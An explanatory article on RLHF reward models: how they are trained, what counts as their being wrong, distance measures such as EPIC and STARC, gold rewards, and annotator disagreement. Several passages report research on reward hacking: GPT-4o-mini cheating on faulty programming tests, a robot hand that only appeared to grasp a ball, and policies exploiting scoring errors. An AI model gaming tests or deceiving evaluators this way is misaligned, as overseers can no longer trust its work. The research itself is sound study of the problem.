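# What it means for a reward model to be misaligned

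## What is a reward model, and what would it be for one to be right?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good the response is. Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people could give, so developers collect a limited number from human annotators, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer with a program instead. Reward models matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and soundness of advice.

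Researchers who call a reward model "misaligned", "misspecified" or "biased" do not all mean the same fault. Knowing how developers build and use reward models makes the faults easier to tell apart.

### From human choices to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to improve the language model, called the "policy" at this stage.

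The preferences usually come as preference pairs, in which an annotator reads one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that marking takes more effort than comparing and that annotators' marks are less consistent. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the annotator thought the chosen response was.

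To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a statistical assumption from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks response A over response B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

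In practice developers take an existing language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so it treats a response chosen for its accuracy the same as one chosen for its cheerful tone.

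Developers have two main uses for the finished scores. One is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is:

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models trained with reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense.

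The other use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy as it is. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Some reward models, called generative reward models, return words instead of a number. Each is a language model that receives a prompt, usually two responses, and written instructions for judging, and then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. *RRC* (2026) describes the basic form, in which the model predicts a label, A or B, that should match the human choice. As with a score, we can ask what a written verdict is supposed to agree with.

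### Four standards, one set of scores

Lambert uses a question about sleep to show how much the style of an answer can vary. Suppose a user asks "How can I sleep better?" and the policy can write three responses. The short answer recommends a fixed bedtime, no coffee after lunch and a dark room. The long answer gives the same three tips under headings, with a friendly opening and a summary. The wine answer warmly recommends a large glass of red before bed. A reward model gives the long answer 2, the short answer 1 and the wine answer 0. Whether those scores are right depends on what we compare them with.

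One can compare the scores with the labels. Suppose a single annotator judged all three pairs and preferred the long answer to the short one and both to the wine. The scores match every choice, so the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the labeled winner higher, is 100%. Accuracy is the most common measure of a reward model's quality, and developers usually calculate it on pairs held back from training.

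The scores may not match the preferences of a population. Suppose the developer surveys 100 users and 60 of them prefer the short answer to the long one. The scores now rank the wrong response first, and they imply that 73 of the 100 would choose the long answer when only 40 do. Such gaps are likely because annotators are rarely a sample of the users. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about half of the annotators on one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. Even a representative sample would hide differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes existing tests for relying on general criteria such as correctness and helpfulness, when the preferred response often depends on who is asking.

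The scores can also be judged against the developer's intended target. Perhaps the developer wants users to sleep better and has no view on headings. Then the short and long answers are equally good, and the wine answer is worse. The scores correctly place the wine answer below the other two, but they also add a point for formatting, which the target does not count. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the target as a "true" reward that nobody observes, and they call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering. Read strictly, that definition makes the sleep scores misspecified, because they rank one answer above another that the true reward rates equally.

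Finally, one can judge the scores by the policy they produce. With best-of-3 sampling, the user gets the long answer, whose tips are sound, so the scores have not harmed the user's sleep. If the developer trains the policy on the scores, its answers will drift toward headings and summaries, and with enough training the padding may crowd out the advice, which researchers call overoptimization. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) applies the policy standard by dividing the target reward earned by a policy trained on the learned reward by the target reward earned by a policy trained on the target itself. A ratio near 1 means that the two policies earned about the same target reward.

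Accuracy does not settle whether a reward model meets the policy standard. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make the target reward rise arbitrarily slowly during training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs clear differences between the scores of responses that the current policy is likely to write. Nearly equal scores provide almost no training signal. Part of the proof assumes a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable probability, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the result.

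The same argument implies that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) similarly found in practice that a policy could do markedly worse when its reward model came from a different family of base models than the policy, even if that reward model had the higher test score. The policy standard is also the hardest to apply. According to Casper and colleagues, the outcome depends on the learning algorithm, the amount of compute and many smaller settings, so a disappointing policy is noisy evidence about the scores.

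### Five ways of being wrong

Most complaints about reward models come down to one of five faults.

- Annotators disagree: the people who labeled the pairs wanted different things, so no single score per response can match them all.
- The scores rest on a spurious feature, a property that goes with being preferred in the data without being a reason for the preference.
- Under distribution shift, scores that are sound on text like the training data become unreliable on other text.
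- A miscalibrated reward model has score gaps that imply the wrong probabilities, even if it ranks every pair correctly.
- With the wrong target, the labels recorded something other than what the developer wanted, so a perfect fit reproduces the mistake.

Recent papers give an example of each of these. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in the preference data they studied to causes such as vague prompts and differing tastes in style, so they are hard to dismiss as random error. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on responses from 21 language models and found that the scores were sensitive to which model had written a response. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the wrong target with Alice, who picks vegetables over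 ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that reads her choice as a matter of taste will cook her more vegetables, when a healthier ice cream would have suited her better.

The faults overlap, and which one applies can depend on the standard. The extra point for the long answer about sleep, for example, is not a fault if the standard is the annotator's labels. It hides a 60–40 disagreement if the standard is users' preferences, and it rewards a spurious feature if the standard is better sleep.

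The field also has no agreed definition of a "misaligned reward model". Wang and colleagues define misspecification by ordering, then define "misalignment" as the difference between the true reward and the learned one on each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also starts from the pointwise difference, but averages its size over what the policy does. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a misspecified reward is a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and the weight on true acceptability measures alignment. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) bounds a "reward misalignment error" by comparing the networks' internal states. Marklund and colleagues look at how well a policy that maximizes the learned reward does on the true one.

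A reward model can be right under one of these definitions and wrong under another. If a reward model matches the true reward exactly and we add 10 to every score, the ordering, the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the best policy stay the same, but the pointwise difference goes from 0 to 10 on every response.

A claim that a reward model is right or wrong should name a standard, a range of text and a use. For example, someone can check the claim that the sleep scores match the annotator's choices on these three responses for best-of-3 sampling. The range of text matters because a ranking of reward models can reverse when it changes. In the experiments in *GRAM* (2025), a reward model that outputs only a score did better on test pairs resembling the training data, while a generative one did better on unfamiliar pairs.

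### When the policy is at fault

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intended, from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that looks correct in training but later turns out to be wrong. Misgeneralization can happen even with a flawless reward, so a chatbot's bad behavior after RLHF doesn't prove that its reward model was wrong.

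The standard demonstration uses a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward exactly matched what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often missed the coin and ran on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and fixed the problem without changing the reward. After training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, the agent could find them anywhere.

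Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a starker case with a small language model. They took one set of multiple-choice questions and put either the label A or the label B in front of each. They first trained the model to imitate two characters, one who answered A questions and refused B questions, and one who did the reverse. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, on A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. On B questions, which were identical apart from the label, it fell from 40% to zero, even though the reward had graded every answer correctly. The researchers built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

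Grading final answers correctly can also miss problems in the reasoning that leads to them. For *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass faulty programming tests by any means, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. They discarded those and trained the model on the honest solutions, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The trained model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to cheat from that reasoning. They doubt that this effect explains cheating in leading commercial models.

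People often call this kind of cheating "reward hacking", which is confusing because they apply the term both to policies and to scores. Wang and colleagues use it for cases where optimization shifts a policy toward outputs that score well but serve the true objective worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines it as the existence of an action whose learned reward far exceeds its true reward, whether or not any policy takes that action. It is clearer to reserve the term for what the policy does and to call the excess reward an error in the scores.

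The forum post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how reward hacking usually happens. The reward model is wrong about some unfamiliar kind of behavior, and the policy then finds that behavior and exploits it. The error was there before the policy found it, and would have been there even if a strong KL penalty had kept the policy away. So although reward hacking can expose an error in the scores, a well-behaved policy doesn't prove that there is none. If the chatbot in the sleep example starts recommending wine, the reward model probably isn't the cause, since it gave that answer the lowest score of the three.

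## When do two reward functions count as different, and by how much?

If a reward model is otherwise flawless, adding 10 to every score makes it misaligned under one published definition but not under others. To settle such cases, researchers need a measure of the distance between two reward functions. A reward function is any rule that assigns scores, whether a network learned it or a person wrote it. The obvious measure, the average gap between the two sets of scores, is a poor one because it can be large when the differences are harmless and tiny when every ranking is reversed.

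### Which changes matter

Suppose the developer in the sleep example decides that brevity counts. The target rewards for the wine answer, the long answer and the short answer are now (0, 1, 2). The reward model's scores, in the same order, are (0, 2, 1).

A constant added to every score is harmless, and it can even differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model could add 10 to every answer about sleep and subtract 50 from every answer about tax, and the best policy would stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves this for training with a KL penalty. The best policy then writes response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to:

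(starting model's probability of y given x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Adding a constant to r multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number is nearly as harmless. In the formula, doubling r has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who doubles β as well gets the original policy back. Scaling also preserves the rankings, although it changes the implied preference probabilities.

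If the reward model stretches the scores unevenly, giving (0, 1, 10) instead of the target's (0, 1, 2), it still ranks every pair correctly and best-of-N sampling still picks the same responses, but reinforcement learning produces a different policy. When the starting model writes the three answers equally often and β is 1, the best policy gives the short answer 67% of the time under the target's scores and more than 99.9% of the time under the stretched scores.

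The average gap between two reward functions' scores doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, the scores (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0, −0.01, −0.02) are almost identical but rank three answers in opposite orders.

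### Regret

A better measure starts from what an error costs. Write J(π) for the average target score of the responses that policy π writes. Then:

regret = J(best policy for the target) − J(best policy for the learned reward)

The best policy for (0, 2, 1) always gives the long answer, which has a target score of 1. Always giving the short answer would score 2, so the regret is 1. The best and worst policies differ by 2 points on the target, so this regret is half the maximum.

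This definition considers only the best policies, which training rarely reaches. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore separates two kinds of equivalence. Two reward functions may share the same best policies, or they may put all policies in the same order, which is a stricter condition. The stretched scores (0, 1, 10) share the target's best policy but not its ordering. A policy that always gives the long answer scores 1 under both reward functions. A policy that gives the short answer 40% of the time and the wine answer otherwise scores 0.8 under the target but 4 under the stretched scores.

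Skalse and colleagues build the stricter condition into a worst-case regret. They consider every switch from one policy to another that the learned reward scores as no worse, and measure the most target reward that any such switch could lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Under the learned reward (0, 1, 10), a policy that always gives the long answer averages 1, the same as a policy that gives the short answer 10% of the time and recommends wine the other 90%. Switching from the first to the second cuts the target score from 1 to 0.2, which is 40% of the range. A real training run might never make that switch, but the reward model does not penalize it, despite having perfect accuracy and zero ordinary regret.

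### The EPIC distance

Measuring regret directly requires training a policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

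Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions without training anything. They designed it for agents that act over many steps, such as simulated robots. For such agents, a reward function scores each transition from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

EPIC first removes "shaping". Designers often speed up learning by paying an agent for progress, for example for each meter it moves toward a door. If the bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ rates each state, the bonuses over a long run add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started. The best policy is therefore the same with or without them. EPIC cancels them by replacing each reward with:

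R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The second term in the brackets subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, it also lowers that average by 5, so subtracting it undoes the change. The first term does the same for s′, and the last term removes any constant.

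EPIC then samples many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. The distance is:

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the reward depends only on the resulting state, the first step shifts every reward by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation. The three answers to the sleep question are just as simple, so we can compute the correlation directly from their scores. The target (0, 1, 2) and the learned scores (0, 2, 1) both average 1, so they deviate from their averages by (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). The products of the paired deviations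 add up to 1, and each set of squared deviations adds up to 2. The correlation is therefore 1/√(2 × 2) = 1/2, and the distance is √((1 − 1/2) / 2) = 0.5.

The table compares four sets of learned scores with the target (0, 1, 2). Both kinds of regret are shares of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Learned scores (wine, long, short) | Average gap in scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Regret | Worst-case regret | EPIC distance |
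|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 11, 12) | 10 | 3 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 2.67 | 3 of 3 | 0% | 40% | 0.21 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 50% | 75% | 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.33 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The average gap is largest for the one reward function that has no fault.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the target's rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

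K measures coverage, so if one of the two best policies makes some transition 100 times as often as that transition appears in the coverage distribution, K is at least 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600 even before K is included, so in practice the theorem establishes little more than that regret goes to zero as the distance does. But the theorem holds no matter how the environment responds to actions, and testing a single trained policy cannot give that guarantee.

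Their experiments used a simulated maze in which an agent had to get around a wall. A reward function learned from labels had a distance of 0.04 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07. Policies trained on these two did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two others, learned from demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies did far worse. The pattern held after the researchers moved the wall.

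They also built a reward function, "Mirage", to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when computed on transitions from an agent moving at random, yet policies trained on it failed badly. Adding transitions from an expert, which got around the wall more often, raised the distance to 0.40. The reliability of an EPIC distance therefore depends on the transitions used to compute it.

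### DARD and STARC

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward of transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on anything like this, so its score is arbitrary and distorts the distance. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states from a model of how the environment works.

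In a task where an agent dodged bouncing balls, one reward function learned from a shaped reward produced policies as good as those trained on the shaped reward itself. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as an unrelated function's, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In a robot-arm task, policies trained on one reward function earned 33 points and policies trained on another earned 82, yet the first function was closer to the true reward under EPIC. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a narrow margin, with distances of 0.064 for the first and 0.050 for the second. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighboring transitions all have similar rewards. DARD also assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment.

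Skalse and colleagues, who include EPIC's lead author, Adam Gleave, argue that neither EPIC nor DARD gives the guarantees about regret that matter. EPIC's theorem compares regret with the size of individual rewards. If those rewards run into the thousands but the best policy earns only 1.1 points more than the worst, losing 1 point looks negligible, even though it is most of what a policy can lose. When regret is measured against the range that policies can actually achieve, EPIC gives no upper bound on worst-case regret. It gives no lower bound either, because it can put a positive distance between reward functions that order all policies identically. DARD came with no regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it.

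Their own family of measures, STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison), removes one more harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Paying 1 point for each outcome, or 2 for one and nothing for the other, gives the same average, so no policy fares better or worse under one scheme than under the other. STARC metrics remove this difference along with shaping, divide each reward function by its overall size, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. For any given environment there are also positive constants L and U such that:

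L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

The upper bound guarantees that worst-case regret is small when the distance is small, and the lower bound guarantees that it is large when the distance is large. In the sleep table, EPIC amounts to a STARC metric because there is only one prompt and one step, and worst-case regret is always between one and two times the distance.

Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can set a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by calculating the distance separately for each environment, so a distance calculated for one environment doesn't apply to another.

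Skalse and colleagues proved that any measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, but those factors can matter in practice. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and calculated how well each measure's distances correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the most comparable STARC metric. A STARC metric that added up absolute differences instead of squared ones reached 0.873. These figures use the regret of best policies, so they test the worst-case theorems only indirectly. Estimates are also less accurate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, though their estimates still ranked the reward functions they tested in the expected order.

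*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) had language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. By EPIC distance, these functions were much closer to the reference rewards than random functions were, but distance barely correlated with the trained policy's benchmark rank (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). Most of the distances fell between 0.2 and 0.45, and EPIC may separate good reward functions from terrible ones better than it separates decent ones from each other. Closeness to the reference is also weak evidence of quality when the reference itself is flawed, as two of them were. Simple scripted policies earned high scores for "walking" and "crawling" by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place.

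### What carries over to language models

Researchers still use reward distances where a true reward is available, which is rarely the case for chatbots. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, reports EPIC distances for models that score a simulated agent's behavior from images. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such measures for datasets that contain true rewards.

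In other respects, reward functions are simpler to compare for chatbots than for robots. A chatbot that answers a single prompt takes one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Shaping can only add a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and there are no impossible transitions to avoid. EPIC, DARD and STARC then do nearly the same thing: subtract each prompt's average score, put both reward functions on the same scale and measure the distance between them.

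Skipping the subtraction can make the comparison misleading. Gleave and colleagues examined a simpler measure, the correlation between two reward functions' total rewards over whole episodes. They showed that bonuses tied to the starting state could push this correlation to either extreme without changing which policies are best. A chatbot's starting state is the prompt, so two reward models that both score coding answers higher than poems could correlate strongly across prompts and still disagree about which answer to each prompt is better.

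A bigger obstacle is covering the range of possible responses. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, almost all of them gibberish. Researchers therefore sample responses from some policy, usually the starting model, but training may favor responses missing from the sample, as in the Mirage experiment.

A KL penalty makes the raw numerical gap between two reward functions more informative. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) limits how much the target rewards of two policies can differ when they are trained with this penalty on different reward functions. The limit is a constant times the root-mean-square gap between the two reward functions on the starting model's own responses. So when the starting model and β are fixed, a small enough gap guarantees similar target rewards, but a large gap may be a harmless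 shift. The constant depends on how much training can multiply the probability of any one response. It is always finite for a model with a fixed vocabulary and limited response length, but training could in principle multiply the probability of a response that the starting model writes once in a trillion tries by nearly a trillion.

The most fundamental problem is that nobody can write down the target reward function, and there may not be a single one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses one samples. Two developers with the same users could therefore arrive at different targets if they sampled different responses.

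### Gold rewards

When the target reward function is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggested training one reward model on a large set of human data as a stand-in and measuring the others against it. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so a reward model that is 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.1 further from the target than the stand-in is. The stand-in's own distance from the target remains unknown.

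In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Asking people to judge that many responses would have cost far too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then measured overoptimization by optimizing policies against the smaller models and tracking the gold score. To make scores comparable, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, which is safe for the reasons given above.

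A gold reward lets researchers calculate regret and see where a learned reward goes wrong, but only relative to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those judgments would have scored the trick as a success. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. All of theirs shared the GPT-3 architecture, and an error that the gold model shared with a smaller one would not be detected. The gold model is also a learned reward model, so it too may fail on the unusual responses that heavy optimization produces.

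*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested some of these assumptions. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and used it as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train policies to write stories. According to the gold judge, policies were usually better when the smaller judge gave its verdict directly than when it reasoned first.

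The researchers then had a different, much larger model compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, barely more than chance. The gold judge also gave its verdicts directly and came from the same model family as the smaller judges. Raychev and colleagues therefore say that preferences shared with the gold judge may explain part of the direct judges' advantage, though their data can't confirm or rule this out. The larger model also came from that family, and no person judged the stories.

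In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was at its peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge is given only two stories at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for repeating itself across hundreds of them. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of the pairs held out from training. We can't tell from this figure how much of the remaining 21% was error by the judge and how much was readers liking different stories.

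## If annotators disagree, is the reward model wrong?

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. The annotators who labeled the training data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%.

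More recent figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels.

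The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on single labels can be above the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose that in every pair, 84% of annotators favor the same response. Two annotators agree when both side with the majority or both side with the minority, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But a reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher matches a random annotator's label 84% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the highest possible accuracy equals the agreement rate. So if annotators agree 73% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

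The limit on accuracy is the average share of annotators who side with the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 63% in the MultiPref dataset, 74% in HelpSteer2, and 84% in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. An accuracy of 63% would be as good as possible on MultiPref but poor on the Reddit summaries.

### Noise, taste or no preference at all

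Developers often assume that annotators share one true preference but sometimes misjudge it, so they collect several labels per pair and keep the majority's choice. Early results seemed to support this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time.

Voting would produce a similar rise even if nobody had made an error, so the rise doesn't show that errors are canceling out. In the 84% example, the majority of three annotators would agree with a fourth person 79% of the time, up from 73%. The calculation is the same whether the other 16% were careless or had different tastes.

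To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read pairs of responses from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. The researchers then sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

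| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
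| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Vague prompts and differences in style played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Hiring more annotators wouldn't settle which response the user wanted. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took some judgment, and three of the researchers reached only moderate agreement when they sorted the same examples.

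A third possibility is that some annotators have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. The paper examines 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. It attributes 25 of them to the annotator having no real preference, and another 14 to judgments apparently formed on the spot, which depended on whatever came to mind. The cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common such labels are.

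They also found that inconsistency does not always average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days. They picked the same response 68% of the time, or 74% if their first preference had been strong. That is no better than the agreement between different people on the InstructGPT project. The sample is small and the tasks differ, but some apparent disagreement between people may be individuals changing their minds.

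### What reward models do with divisive pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split among annotators implies equal scores, so divisive pairs should have small score gaps, but Zhang and colleagues found that they usually don't. One of their reward models, which predicted marks out of 5, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the winner. The average gap was still 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

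The researchers then tested whether a small gap could identify a divisive pair. They measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. Random guessing would score 50%. Standard reward models, including two public ones with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 40% and 49%. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

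A language model acting as a judge had the same problem. It picked a winner in 74% of the divisive MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. Among the divisive prompts found in an existing benchmark, 21 raised the question of whether the chatbot should answer at all. For these, the benchmark's judge always scored the response that complied above the one that refused.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores correlated less well with average human ratings where annotators disagreed more. Some of that drop is a statistical effect. When the votes split evenly, the average difference between the two responses is close to zero, so there is little for the scores to correlate with.

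Even perfectly fitted reward scores don't show whether annotators disagree. Two responses can get the same score because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the annotators strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. A developer might pick either response at random if annotators are indifferent, but would want to know if they are split.

### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on many people's choices produces a reward model that ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, not by average utility across people, as one might hope. A response's utility is a number for how much it is worth to a given person. Its Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses when a random annotator judges. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread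 evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

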